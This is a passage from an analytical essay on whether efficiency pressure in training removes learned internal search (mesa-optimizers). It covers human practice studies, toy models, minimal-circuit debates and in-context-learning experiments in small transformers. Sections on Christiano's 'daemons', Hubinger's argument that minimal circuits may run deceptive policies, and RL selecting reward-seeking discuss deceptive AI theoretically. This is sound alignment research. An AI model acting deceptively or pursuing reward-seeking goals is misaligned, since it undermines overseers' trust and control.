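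A model-based player weights the current value of each second pair by the 70% or 30% chance of reaching it. Suppose the best picture in pair B wins 60% of the time and the best in pair C wins 40%. The option that usually leads to B is then worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, and the other option is worth 0.46. The two strategies differ most clearly after an uncommon transition. If an option leads to the less likely pair and the player wins, a model-free player tends to repeat that option, while a model-based player switches to the option that usually leads to the winning pair.

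The experimenters estimated a weight w for each player, where 0 means purely model-free choice and 1 means purely model-based choice. On some trials they added a memory task, in which two digits of different physical sizes flashed with the first pair of pictures. After the outcome, the player had to recall which digit had been larger, in size or in value.

On the first day, w was 0.12 lower under this load in a group of 22 people, so planning seemed to need attention. Another 23 people practised only the choice task for two days, and adding the memory task on the third day produced no detectable drop in their w. The first group did both tasks on all three days. Between the first day and the third, its w rose by 0.32 under load and by 0.11 without it, so practice had made these people more model-based, especially under load.

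The groups were small, and failing to detect a drop among 23 people doesn't rule one out. The experimenters also excluded 16 people who scored below 70% on the memory task, so the results come from people who could manage both tasks at once. The group with the large rise had also practised the memory task, which may explain part of its improvement. Under load, the trained group still learned more slowly from recent rewards and made more random choices.

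Economides and colleagues consider several explanations, which differ in what happens to the planner. People may calculate more efficiently, or may need less effort for supporting work such as recognising the pictures. Either change would streamline the planner. Earlier brain-imaging work found that training can shift demanding tasks from prefrontal to parietal and striatal regions. Alternatively, people may plan in advance, doing the model-based calculation at the end of each trial and storing the result for the next choice. Finally, they may learn a heuristic that only looks model-based, such as crediting the opposite first option after an uncommon transition. This would at least bypass the planner, and the data cannot rule it out.

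The task is also flawed, because it doesn't contain the trade-off between accuracy and effort that theorists had assumed, as Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) showed in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*. If planning takes effort and earns little extra, the efficiency argument predicts that practised players will drop it. They apparently didn't, but they had so little to gain or lose that the experiment is a weak test of what people do when the savings matter.

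The result also seems to conflict with older research on habits. In a typical experiment, an animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food worthless. Animals that have had extended training are more likely to keep pressing. Economides and colleagues suggest that extended training strengthens a habit when the link between action and reward is fixed, whereas their participants practised a task in which the best action kept changing. So humans and animals do show something like compilation when one response stays correct, though an animal that acts from habit may still be able to plan.

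*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) provides a richer test, using a version of tic-tac-toe with about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions. The first player to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board wins. The researchers fitted a search program to each player's moves. The program scores a position by counting certain patterns of pieces, looks further along the most promising line of play, drops poor branches, and sometimes overlooks a pattern. In games between people, it predicted about 41% of the moves held back from the fitting. The parts of the board it searched also resembled those players looked at, and variants without tree search predicted moves less well.

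Thirty people then played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their average rating rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to score about 63% against a player of their original strength. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Changes in how players scored positions lowered the rating by about 7 points, and these three measures don't account for the remaining 15 or so. Estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, even though people played faster in later sessions.

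This is close to the opposite of what the analogy predicts. If experience had compiled search into heuristics, the scoring of positions should have improved while planning became shallower. Among 1,000 mobile app users who had played at least 100 games, scoring did improve, from a lower starting point than in the laboratory, but planning also became deeper.

Pattern recognition and search may even depend on each other. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that stronger players were better at reconstructing the patterns that the program uses to score positions. They suggest that recognising these patterns faster lets a player evaluate more positions per second and so look further ahead. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place the study in a long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from pattern recognition or from looking ahead.

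However, the depth figures depend on the fitted program. It estimates that players plan four to six moves ahead, more than they tend to report, partly because it often keeps searching after its choice has settled. A version that stops earlier gives lower figures but the same increase with experience. Deeper planning also doesn't always improve play. In another experiment, people with 20 seconds per move planned deeper than people with 5 seconds but played no better, apparently because they overlooked more patterns. About a hundred games is also little practice. Chess has many features that take years to learn, and the researchers expect knowledge of them to matter more there.

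People may not search much when they first play a game. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) compares a model of quick, shallow simulation with an expert model, based on the practised four-in-a-row players, that looks about five moves ahead. It concludes that people use the quick, shallow kind in games they have never played. In some games, then, practice seems to build search rather than turn slow deliberation into automatic skill.

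Practice can also make a search shorter. *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum* describes a computer model of the brain in which one part proposes plans and another accepts or rejects them. At first the proposals are almost random and the model needs many rounds. With training, the first proposal is more often acceptable, so the same system needs fewer rounds. The model with this learned proposer did worse on new cases, so even shortening a search can reduce generality somewhat. This is a simulation, though, and the four-in-a-row players instead used the effort they saved to look further ahead.

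### How far the comparison with networks holds

Brains are under more pressure than most networks to avoid long calculations. Hubinger observes in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that the brain has a huge amount of memory close at hand but performs serial steps slowly. It can store information more easily than it can carry out long chains of calculation, so its learning should resemble a speed prior more than a simplicity prior. The post adds that evolution selected for energy efficiency, which tends to go with speed.

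Hubinger uses the comparison to argue that a preference for speed is compatible with solving complex tasks, since humans solve them, but also warns that nobody knows how much of human ability comes from that preference and how much from other features of the brain. The comparison has a further weakness when applied to compilation, because an ordinary forward pass takes the same time whether it searches or recalls. The pressure that favours stored answers in a brain is therefore mostly missing. A network is more like a four-in-a-row player with a fixed time for each move. If training makes each evaluation take less computation, the network can use the computation saved for more evaluations.

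Speed may not be the right explanation for why human skills become automatic. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) presents a model that favours short descriptions and, as a result, reproduces the split between controlled and automatic processing across several areas of psychology. If a preference for simplicity can produce habits in people, human habits are not clear evidence of what a penalty on running time would do.

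Unlike trained language models, people also learn while they act. In Logan's theory, solving a problem leaves a memory of it, even if the person didn't mean to remember it or got the answer wrong. A language model's weights stay fixed after training unless developers train it again, so answering the same question repeatedly doesn't make it faster. Even during training, a method that already gives the right answer leaves little error to make the network memorize that answer.

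Russin, Pavlick and Frank examine this interaction directly in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (2024), and extend that work in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (2025). They compare in-context learning to human reasoning in working memory, and in-weights learning to slow learning by trial and error. One task, which other researchers had given to people, assigns each of 25 coloured animals a place on a grid, where the colour sets one coordinate and the animal sets the other. The learner sees nine examples and must place the remaining 16.

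A small transformer that could learn only through weight updates memorised the nine examples but did badly on the other 16. The researchers then trained a transformer on 12,000 tasks of the same kind, each with its own assignment of places. With its weights frozen, this network needed only nine examples from a new task to place the unseen animals almost perfectly, provided related examples came together. Order had a similar effect on people: 47 of the 58 who saw related examples together worked out the unseen places, compared with 36 of the 60 who saw them mixed. This similarity is partly by design, because all 12,000 training tasks had presented related examples together.

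When Russin and colleagues let the prepared network update its weights as well, in-context learning competed with learning in the weights. When in-context learning succeeded, the network made few errors and its weights changed little. When they blocked its attention to some of the examples, it made more errors, stored more in its weights, and later remembered more when the examples were absent. They cite a similar trade-off in people, who learn more slowly under a heavier load on working memory but retain more afterwards.

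For the efficiency argument, this means that successful run-time work can protect against its own compilation. The network that reasoned best from its examples was under the least pressure to memorise them. This protection is incomplete because small remaining errors can add up over a long run, and other small transformers have lost in-context learning as training continued. The tasks also required inferring a rule but not planning ahead, and Russin and colleagues don't present their networks as full models of human learning. The experiment also has no direct equivalent of the pressure in premise 1, which is a penalty on the run-time work itself.

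Reinforcement learning is closer to human practice, since the model attempts problems and training strengthens the attempts that score well. But without a length penalty, a slow success gets the same reward as a quick one. A person who solves the algebra puzzle slowly has a reason to look for a quicker method even if no teacher penalizes slowness, because the slow method takes more of their own time and effort.

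The remaining difference is whether a general method stays in use once specialised skills have taken over. Someone who practises factor pairs for a month still uses general reasoning to shop, argue and find the way to unfamiliar places, so the fact that they keep this ability doesn't show that practice alone would have preserved it. A network trained only on factor pairs has a single objective and a fixed set of data, and if it has stored answers for that whole set, it no longer needs the general method during training. The human evidence therefore applies better to a network that keeps meeting unfamiliar problems in training than to one that repeats a narrow task.

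## Whether heuristics stay cheaper when tasks are varied and cases are new

Premise 2 of the efficiency argument says that heuristics do as well as the optimizer on the training tasks and take less compute to run. This is easier to believe for a dozen fixed mazes than for chess, where most games soon reach a position that neither player has seen before. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that training a network of tuned heuristics did not scale to chess, Go and shogi. They thought that a network without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well.

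They attribute this to the games being diverse and branching. Training must prepare a heuristic for every instance it might face, while a search only has to find a good action for the current one. A search can also respond to a new situation immediately, whereas training can correct a heuristic only after it has failed.

### A budget split between training and running

Hubinger and colleagues describe this contrast with a toy model. Training supplies P bits of optimization, roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The environment consists of N instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. The trained network can apply x bits of its own optimization to the instance it faces, but training must first use f(x) bits to give it this ability.

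Training spends the remaining P − f(x) bits on tuning heuristics. Since no heuristic helps with more than one instance, it has to divide this effort among all N. The network doesn't have to divide its own x bits, because it spends them all on the current instance. The total optimization for each instance is therefore

(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that the base optimizer chooses the x that makes this total largest, with f(x) no greater than P.

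Suppose, for illustration, that P is 10,000 bits. A network that doesn't search uses none of them to build a search, so f(0) = 0. For any x above zero, let f(x) = 2,500 + x², where 2,500 is the number of bits needed to get a working search at all and the x² term means that each further bit of x takes more than the last. Without search, each instance receives 10,000/N bits. With search, the best x is N/2, as long as P is large enough to allow it, and each instance receives 7,500/N + N/4 bits. With 50 instances, each receives 200 bits from heuristics and 162.5 with search. With 150 instances, each receives 66.7 bits from heuristics and 87.5 with search. The two are equal at 100 instances.

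The 2019 model doesn't penalize running time. A simple extension, which Hubinger and colleagues do not make, subtracts λx from the total, where λ is the penalty for each bit of optimization at run time. The best x is then (1 − λ)N/2, again within the budget.

| Instances (N) | Time charge (λ) | Heuristics only | Best optimizer, after the charge | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 66.7 | 87.5 | Optimizer |
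| 150 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 59.4 | Heuristics |
| 300 | 0 | 33.3 | 86.6 | Optimizer |
| 300 | 0.5 | 33.3 | 43.8 | Optimizer |

The break-even point is now 100/(1 − λ), so a charge of 0.5 raises it from 100 instances to 200. The efficiency argument is right between those two numbers, where the optimizer would win without the charge but loses with it. Above 200, the optimizer wins anyway. If λ is below 1, then, the charge raises the amount of diversity that search needs but doesn't remove its advantage. If λ is 1 or more, the charge for each bit of search at least cancels its contribution. No amount of diversity can help in that case, because diversity spreads the tuning of heuristics more thinly but doesn't reduce the time charge on each instance.

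A time charge proportional to x understates how long some kinds of search take. Each bit halves the set of candidates, so a search that compares candidates one at a time gets about 20 bits from a million comparisons. It would need about 4 × 10²² comparisons to get 75 bits, the best value in the first row of the table, so this kind of search has a practical limit. If that limit is 20 bits and there is no time charge, the break-even point in this example is 145 instances instead of 100. To go much further, a search has to rule out large groups of candidates at once.

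The model also concerns which kind of network to build, whereas compiling away starts with an optimizer that already exists. By then, training has used f(x), and removing the search doesn't recover those steps. The search can still become redundant. If perfect performance takes 60 bits per instance, heuristics alone need 9,000 bits of tuning to provide it on 150 instances. After that much tuning, the search adds only running time, and even a small penalty on running time would favour removing it. With 1.5 million instances, the heuristics would need 90 million bits. If the training data keep presenting new instances, N grows along with P and heuristics may never make the search redundant. On these assumptions, compiling should work best in a long training run on a fixed and fairly small set of problems.

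### What counts as a different instance

This argument depends on each instance needing its own policy. Hubinger and colleagues admit that their definition of N is somewhat vague. For example, it isn't clear whether N is larger in an environment that keeps the same broad features while its details vary at random, or in one that contains two very different categories of similar instances.

If one heuristic covers many instances, training divides its effort by the number of different policies needed, which may be far smaller than the number of inputs. An 8-by-8 grid has 112 places for an internal wall, which allows about 5 × 10³³ arrangements. No table could store a route for each, but a simple rule solves every arrangement that has a route and no loops. The rule blocks off every square that has only one way out, except the entrance and exit, and repeats until no such squares remain. The squares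 still open form the route. This rule never compares two routes, and because it covers all these mazes, N is effectively 1 and the toy model overwhelmingly favours heuristics.

Vendrov makes a similar point with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. In the comments on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, he says it is superhuman in a very complex domain but very likely doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts. This is his judgement, without evidence from inside the network. If he is right, even a huge variety of situations doesn't make search necessary.

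Hubinger and colleagues make a different assumption that favours search. They treat f(x) as roughly independent of N, because optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment. That is reasonable for a thousand mazes with the same rules. But a search also has to predict what its candidates would do, and learning to predict the results of chess moves doesn't teach a network to plan a delivery route. If the instances follow many different sets of rules, training has to teach the network those rules as well, so f(x) rises. Search is therefore most favoured when many problems share the same rules and no shortcut covers them all.

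*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a more recent toy model to study when reinforcement learning selects for reasoning about how to obtain reward (reward-seeking) over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. In this model too, diversity can compensate for a poor starting position, so reward-seeking can start out less probable and still dominate if training is diverse enough. When starting probability and diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line, so each halving of the starting probability requires diversity to increase by a roughly constant factor. Reward-seeking, like search, is a general method competing with specialised ones, though the two are not the same. Both results come from models whose assumptions largely determine the answer. Experiments that vary the number of tasks used to train small transformers test the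 question more directly.

### Whether the fastest program can contain a search

If efficiency pressure is strong enough to select the fastest possible program for a task, could that program be an optimizer? The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked a version of this question in *Open question* (2018): can the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) that solves a problem be a "daemon"? A daemon is a program with its own goals that solves the problem only because doing so happens to serve them.

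Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task would not contain a daemon. If a daemon works out that it should make good predictions, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just make them. But he had no proof. One difficulty is that a daemon's parts may be extremely tangled, or even cryptographically scrambled. No efficient procedure could then turn the daemon's circuit into the smaller one, so a proof would have to show that the smaller circuit exists without giving a practical way to build it.

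Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit for a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer of any kind, which is a broader claim than Christiano's intuition supports. The answer to "should I predict well?" is the same for every input, so it can be built into a circuit, but the way through a maze depends on the maze. A circuit can't drop the search for a route unless it has some other way to find one.

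Later that year, Hubinger (2019) argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that a penalty on computation would not guarantee safety. The argument uses meta-learning, in which a system must learn something new each time it runs. For example, an input might contain labelled images and one more image to classify. The fastest way to handle all tasks of this form may well be to train a model on the labelled images, since that is what people do.

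The argument assumes that, for some set of such tasks, the smallest circuit with a given average performance works by searching for a good policy and then running it. It also assumes that on at least one of the tasks the search finds a policy with an unwanted property, which in Hubinger's case is deception. The whole set can be combined into one large task, which draws one of the original tasks at random and lets the circuit see which it is. Performance on the large task is the same as average performance across the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. The large task is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit searches and sometimes runs a deceptive policy.

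However, the argument assumes without proof that the smallest circuit searches, and this assumption is the part that matters for premise 2. A commenter noted that the proof doesn't rely on any property of deception or on the circuit searching. It transfers whatever is true of the smallest circuit for a set of tasks to the combined task. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be made more general, but said that the details about search explain why its assumptions might hold. Vendrov rejects the assumption about search, arguing that search is not the most efficient method for modern tasks and network architectures. He adds that Hubinger was asking whether a time penalty can rule out deception completely, whereas his own post is about what usually happens.

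Another commenter on Hubinger's post challenged the assumption more directly. People use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write the program themselves, but a directly written program would be faster if anyone could find it. Requiring the fastest program should remove all unnecessary computation, so it should replace any search with its correct output. In a predictable environment, the program would need to store only the best sequence of actions. With several tasks, it could first identify the task and then run the stored policy for it.

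Hubinger had partly anticipated this. The smallest circuit would probably look like a lookup table at first, but the table needs more gates for every problem it covers, while a learning algorithm takes about the same time per problem regardless of how many there are. In reply to the comment, Hubinger gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, where it seems hard to do better than gradient descent if the set of functions is large enough. The commenter accepted that a table wouldn't work for an infinite set of inputs, but still expected the fastest program to be a combination of very good heuristics that solve the problem directly. In the commenter's view, people use meta-learning when they don't know enough about a problem to write those heuristics down.

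The commenter's argument is strongest when the result of the search is settled before the input arrives. A program that always runs on the same maze doesn't need to search for the route. In meta-learning, the input contains information that was unavailable when the program was built, so the program has to do some work at run time. That work may not be a search. A formula is enough to fit a straight line to new data, although no single formula gives the minimum of every convex function. The fastest program for a diverse set of tasks is therefore unlikely to be a lookup table, but it could be a direct method that never compares candidate solutions.

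Neither side proved its position, and an answer would not settle what happens in real training, because gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit. Christiano thought the question mattered little in itself, since almost all realistic learning methods are also strongly biased toward simplicity.

### Search that reuses its heuristics

Wentworth argues that an efficient search is largely made of heuristics, and that training might produce such a search for this reason. In Premise 2, by contrast, heuristics and search are competing alternatives.

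His main point is that general-purpose search is retargetable, meaning that the same procedure works for new goals. A route-finder that can plan a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle can also plan one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which may be the first part of the longer trip. The search can therefore call itself on smaller problems. A network needs only one copy of a retargetable search to plan the whole trip and all its parts, but would need a separate version for each if the goal were built into the search.

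Breaking a problem up also reduces the number of options to compare. A plan with ten stages and four options at each has 1,048,576 possible versions, but a planner that can settle each stage separately has to consider only 40 options. Leon Lang, commenting on Wentworth's post, asked whether solving the smaller problems still involves generating and testing possibilities. Wentworth replied that this is fine for small problems, because the number of possibilities becomes unmanageable only when a problem has many dimensions. Most of the effort goes into reducing a large problem to small ones. But real problems rarely divide this neatly, because a choice at one stage often limits the options at the next.

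Heuristics guide a general search towards promising parts of the problem. If every new goal needed its own heuristics, the search would lose much of its advantage. Wentworth argues that it may keep that advantage, partly because some methods produce heuristics for almost any problem. For example, a planner can ignore most of the constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use the solution as a guide to the full one. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the exit, and the search can use the length of that line to choose which partial paths to extend first.

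He also observes that heuristics tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal. Someone with a crowded calendar does well to choose the time first, whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema. Similarly, straight-line distance helps in planning most road journeys, wherever they begin and end. A heuristic learned once in training can therefore serve many goals. In a region with 1,000 towns, there are 999,000 possible journeys between towns. A table needs an entry for each journey, while a search that uses straight-line distance needs only a road map and the towns' positions.

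Wentworth adds that a search can store its solutions to problems that come up often. It might store the route from home to the motorway and reuse it at the start of many journeys. Efficiency pressure would encourage this too, and the network would then answer a growing share of familiar questions from memory. But the search would be what uses these stored answers, and it would still have to work out the rest of each route.

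Vendrov agreed that general ways of producing heuristics are a strong reason to expect internal optimizers that resemble A*, and said the post had moved him substantially towards expecting them despite the extra computation. But he thought the argument from recursion applied only to recurrent networks, which run the same weights repeatedly, and so not to the transformers that were popular in 2022. This objection is weaker for looped transformers and for language models that feed their own written reasoning back in as input.

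Wentworth argued that training favours compact procedures because they leave more parameters free to vary. Vendrov objected that if large models had so many free parameters, developers should be able to distil a model like GPT-3 into one with 10 to 100 times fewer parameters. In practice, he said, they could shrink a model only by about a factor of two before performance fell dramatically. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a model in which half of the directions in parameter space are free already has a great deal of freedom. The free directions also need not line up with individual parameters, so a developer can't necessarily delete one parameter for each free direction.

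Even if Vendrov is right about compactness, Wentworth's point about shared heuristics weakens premise 2. Training that improves heuristics may also make search more efficient instead of removing it. Wentworth's argument is theoretical, and how far this happens in practice depends on whether training has found a search to improve.

### Rare cases and new ones

A network might keep a search for the few inputs its heuristics can't handle. Suppose the heuristics take 100 steps and the search takes 100,000. If the network uses the search for one input in a thousand, the average is about 200 steps. If it uses the search for one input in a million, the average is about 100.1, and removing the search would save only a tenth of a step per input. A penalty on average time therefore puts less pressure on a search that is used less often.

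Being rare is still dangerous for other reasons. Let ε be the fraction of training inputs that need the search, b the improvement in score when it solves one of them, and c the time charge for running it once. Let k be the cost of keeping the machinery in the weights, which is the same whether the network uses it or not. Keeping the search is worthwhile if

ε(b − c) > k

The average benefit and time penalty of the search both shrink as the cases that need it become rarer, but the storage penalty stays the same. With a benefit of b = 1, a time penalty of c = 0.2 and a storage penalty of k = 0.0001, the search is worth keeping if the network needs it on more than one input in 8,000. Tripling the time penalty to 0.6 raises that threshold only to one in 4,000. As long as c stays well below b, the threshold depends more on storage than on time.

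Gradient descent also gets little information from rare cases, and it must use that information to maintain the search against weight decay. At the settings DeepSeek reported for its smaller V4 model, weight decay halves an unused weight about every 26,000 steps. A case that appears once every 1,000 steps would only have to restore the roughly 2.6% lost since it last appeared, while one that appears once every 26,000 steps would have to double the remaining weight each time.

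Some evidence from board games suggests that training gives priority to common cases. *Scaling laws and Zipf's law in AlphaZero* reports that positions in games played by AlphaZero, DeepMind's board game program, follow Zipf's law, which means that a position's frequency falls as a power of its rank. AlphaZero agents learn the most frequent positions first during training. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* traces the law to the tree structure of the games, which is plausible because many games share opening positions before branching. However, AlphaZero's developers supplied its search by hand, so these results suggest which positions a learned function masters first but can't show whether a learned search would survive efficiency pressure.

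Zipf's law can also help a general search, because rare cases may be common together. Suppose there are a million kinds of problem, each with a frequency inversely proportional to its rank. The thousand most common kinds make up about 52% of the inputs. The other 999,000 make up about 48%, although each occurs less than once in 14,000 inputs. A separate heuristic for one of these rare kinds would receive very little training signal, but a search that solved all of them would be used almost half the time. Whether the search survives therefore depends on how often the network meets any problem that its heuristics can't solve. A search that served only one rare kind of problem would be much more likely to be removed.

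The results change if training penalizes the slowest input instead of the average. In the example with 100 and 100,000 steps, using the search once in a million inputs barely affects the average but raises the maximum a thousandfold. A strong enough worst-case penalty could remove a search that an average-time penalty would hardly discourage, because the network would be penalized for the search's full length while benefiting from it on only one input in a million. But if one training problem is important enough to justify 100,000 steps, the penalty no longer discourages the network from using up to 100,000 steps on all the others.

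In all of these cases, the network also has to recognise when its heuristics will fail. It must run this test on familiar inputs too, so average-time pressure can favour removing the test even when the search itself adds almost no time. The colliding-spheres example in *Musings on the Speed Prior* shows how much computation a program can save by covering only familiar cases. With 1,000 spheres in the box, checking every pair for collisions takes 499,500 checks at each moment, while checking only neighbouring pairs takes 6,000 if each sphere has 12 close neighbours.

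The saving in this example applies at every moment, while the errors appear only when distant spheres meet. If such meetings are rare in the training data, training with a strong enough preference for speed will favor the faster program despite its errors. If they never happen in training, the general program scores no higher. Hubinger describes a similar problem with loops. A fast program may have a fixed number of repetitions written into it instead of checking whether it needs another, and it will then fail on any input that needs more repetitions than the training inputs did.

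Speed and generality don't always conflict, even in this example. A program could regularly update its list of which spheres are neighbours. This would take somewhat more computation than a fixed list but far less than checking every pair, and the program would still work after the spheres had mixed. Hubinger also points out that a preference for small circuits should still produce a program that handles collisions at new positions within the same neighbourhood.

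Whether training data are varied enough to prevent such failures depends on what the network will encounter later. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Wentworth's post, argued that agents in the real world often face problems whose answers they couldn't have memorised, because they had never met anything similar. Where failure is fatal, this creates direct pressure for a general ability to solve problems. Ruthenis saw something similar in machine learning, where developers often avoid repeating training examples. But a new example may follow a familiar pattern. A million new arrangements of spheres would not teach a program to handle mixing if the spheres stayed with their neighbours in every one.

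## Small transformers that lose or keep in-context learning

Premises 3 and 4 of the efficiency argument are that gradient descent can find heuristics that do what the optimizer does, and that the optimizer's machinery then fades. Researchers can check both in transformers small enough to train for millions of steps and test along the way. Most of these experiments concern in-context learning, which appears early in training and later disappears in some networks, but appears late and stays in others. None of the experiments penalized running time, so any fading must have another cause.

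### A task with two solutions

Until 2023, researchers mostly assumed that a network that had acquired in-context learning would keep it. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested this assumption with Omniglot, a dataset with 20 handwritten examples of each of 1,623 characters from many alphabets. The network saw eight images, each followed by a label, and then had to label a ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, and another three showed a single different character, so the network couldn't succeed by picking the most frequent label.

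Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could solve the task in two ways. It could find a matching image in the context and copy its label (in-context learning), or it could memorise the labels of all 1,600 training characters and ignore the context (in-weights learning).

The researchers measured the two abilities separately. For in-context learning, they showed the network two characters and randomly assigned them the labels 0 and 1 in each sequence. These labels were unrelated to the training labels, so the network could beat 50% only by reading the context. For in-weights learning, they kept the training labels but left the ninth image's character out of the context, so the network could beat chance, about 1 in 1,600, only by remembering the label from training.

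A 12-layer transformer first learned to use the context. As training continued, its accuracy on the in-context test peaked and then declined, while its accuracy on the in-weights test slowly rose. The training loss, which measures the network's error on the training task, fell throughout. Most of these runs lasted 50 million steps. Earlier experiments with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so they did not show the decline.

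Researchers already knew that a network could lose in-context learning if some training contexts contained no matching image, because it could only answer those cases by memorising labels. Singh and colleagues always included a match, so their network never had to memorise labels.

Making the network deeper didn't prevent the decline in in-context learning. Training on more characters slowed it, but adding more drawings of each character made it steeper. With the total fixed at 256,000 image–label pairs, 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each produced a higher peak and a slower decline than 1,600 characters with 160 drawings each, possibly because the network sees each character less often and has less chance to memorise it. This fits the toy model of diversity, in which more instances favour computation at run time, but here diversity only postponed the change.

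When some characters were moderately more common than others, in-context learning peaked much later and then declined slowly. It never appeared when a few characters dominated the data.

A penalty on the size of the weights had a stronger effect. At moderate strengths, it stopped the decline in in-context learning for as long as the researchers trained the network, and in-weights learning faded instead. They concluded that the in-context solution needs smaller weights. When the penalty was too strong, in-context learning faded again and the network didn't learn to memorise either.

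In this experiment, efficiency pressure on the weights helped preserve the run-time method. Penalizing either the image encoder or the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located stored facts, reduced the decline. Penalizing only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the input, did not prevent it. The penalty therefore seems to have worked by making memorisation harder.

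### What remained after the fading

Several of the same researchers later looked inside a smaller network to see what had changed (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*). The network was a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Each input contained two labelled images of characters and a third image to label, which always showed one of the same two characters. There were 12,800 characters, again with fixed labels.

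The experiments used four tests. Suppose training always labels character A as 24 and character B as 25, and the network must now label a new drawing of A.

| Test | Context | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| New labels | A and B, labelled 0 and 1 at random | A correct answer requires in-context learning |
| No help | Neither A nor the label 24 | A correct answer requires memory alone |
| Label only | The label 24, next to some other character | A correct answer can combine memory with a label from the context |
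| Swapped labels | A labelled 25 and B labelled 24 | 25 means the network follows the context; 24 means it follows memory |

In-context learning again appeared and faded, but pure memorisation did not replace it. By the end of training, the network almost never answered correctly without help from the context (0.08% accuracy, against 0.008% for guessing). But in the label-only test, it chose the correct label from the two available 98.7% of the time. It had memorised enough to recognise the character's label, but not enough to produce it unaided. Singh and colleagues call this "context-constrained in-weights learning".

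The new strategy shared parts with the old one, in-context learning, which took two steps. In layer 1, attention heads (components that pass information from one position to another) copied information about each image to the position of its label. In layer 2, other heads selected the label paired with a matching image and copied it to the output. As training went on, the layer 1 heads switched from attending to the image to attending to the label itself. The layer 2 heads continued to select a label from the context and copy it.

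To check this, the researchers took saved versions of the network from throughout training and replaced layer 2 in each with its final version. This made little difference to the network's behaviour, except in versions from the earliest part of training. When they instead fixed layer 1 as it was at a particular point, the behaviour stopped changing from then on. The switch between strategies therefore happened almost entirely in layer 1.

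This result is mixed for premise 4, because training removed one half of the in-context mechanism and reused the other. Someone who examined only layer 2 at the end of the run would find the heads that had once carried out in-context learning and might wrongly conclude that the network could still do it.

The two strategies also helped each other develop. When the labels changed in every context, so that only in-context learning could work, the network made almost no progress for a long time. It learned quickly when given the finished layer 2 from the original run. In-context learning was easier to acquire when the slower strategy was also possible, because the network was already developing layer 2 for that strategy, and in-context learning needed the same layer.

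The later strategy did not depend on in-context learning in the same way. When the researchers blocked in-context learning by preventing the layer 1 heads from attending to the previous position, the later strategy still developed on roughly its usual schedule. This fits the compiler analogy poorly, because gradient descent found the specialised method without first finding the general one.

Once the later strategy was fully formed, in-context learning did not appear even on data that would normally encourage it. In the experiment, a network trained first on data that only the later strategy could solve, then on the ordinary data. In-context learning rose temporarily if the switch came early, but did not rise if it came late.

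They summarise these interactions in a small mathematical model. Let M₁ be the error of the in-context mechanism and M₂ the error of the later one. Training minimises

(M₁ + μ) × M₂ + α × C

where C measures how far the network builds the parts specific to both mechanisms at once, α sets how strongly the two compete, and μ is a small disadvantage of the in-context mechanism. Because the errors multiply, learning either mechanism lowers the total. But even if M₁ falls to zero, a loss of μ × M₂ remains, so training keeps improving the later mechanism. The competition term then drives out the in-context part.

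In the simulations, the later mechanism was slower to learn because its own part consisted of 160 numbers, compared with 20 for the in-context mechanism. The in-context mechanism appeared first whether μ was 0.1 or zero, but it then vanished at 0.1 and stayed at zero. The model therefore predicts that in-context learning will last if its small disadvantage disappears.

### Why the memorised answers win

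That disadvantage probably comes from how attention works. An attention head gives every position in the context a weight above zero, so a copied answer includes some of the wrong label. A memorised label doesn't depend on finding a match in the context. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that training keeps favouring memorisation because of this imprecision, even when both methods pick the correct label every time.

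The usual training loss rewards confidence as well as correctness. If a network gives the correct label probability p, its loss is −ln p. As an illustration, a network that copies the right label with 99% confidence has a loss of about 0.01, while one that remembers it with 99.99% confidence has a loss of about 0.0001. The loss can therefore keep falling after accuracy has reached 100%.

The experiments in 2025 tested the idea by including in the context the exact image that the network had to label, instead of a different drawing of the same character. This made copying easier, while memorising remained as useful as before because the labels were still fixed. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network. It also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer network, although that network had not fully lost in-context learning by the end of the run even when the drawings differed.

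This is good evidence that accuracy drove the fading. Both methods use the same number of layers, so memorisation was no faster in any of these runs. Training moved towards memorisation when it gave slightly better predictions and stopped when that advantage disappeared.

Competition for space inside the network may also contribute to the decline of in-context learning. Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly in wider networks. They also trained separate networks on data that only memorisation or only in-context learning could solve. Extra width consistently improved memorisation but not in-context learning, which suggests that wider networks preserved in-context learning because memorisation interfered with it less.

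Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, give a more general account of when memory should win. They imagine a network with two predictors and a gate that chooses between them:

f = αg + (1 − α)h

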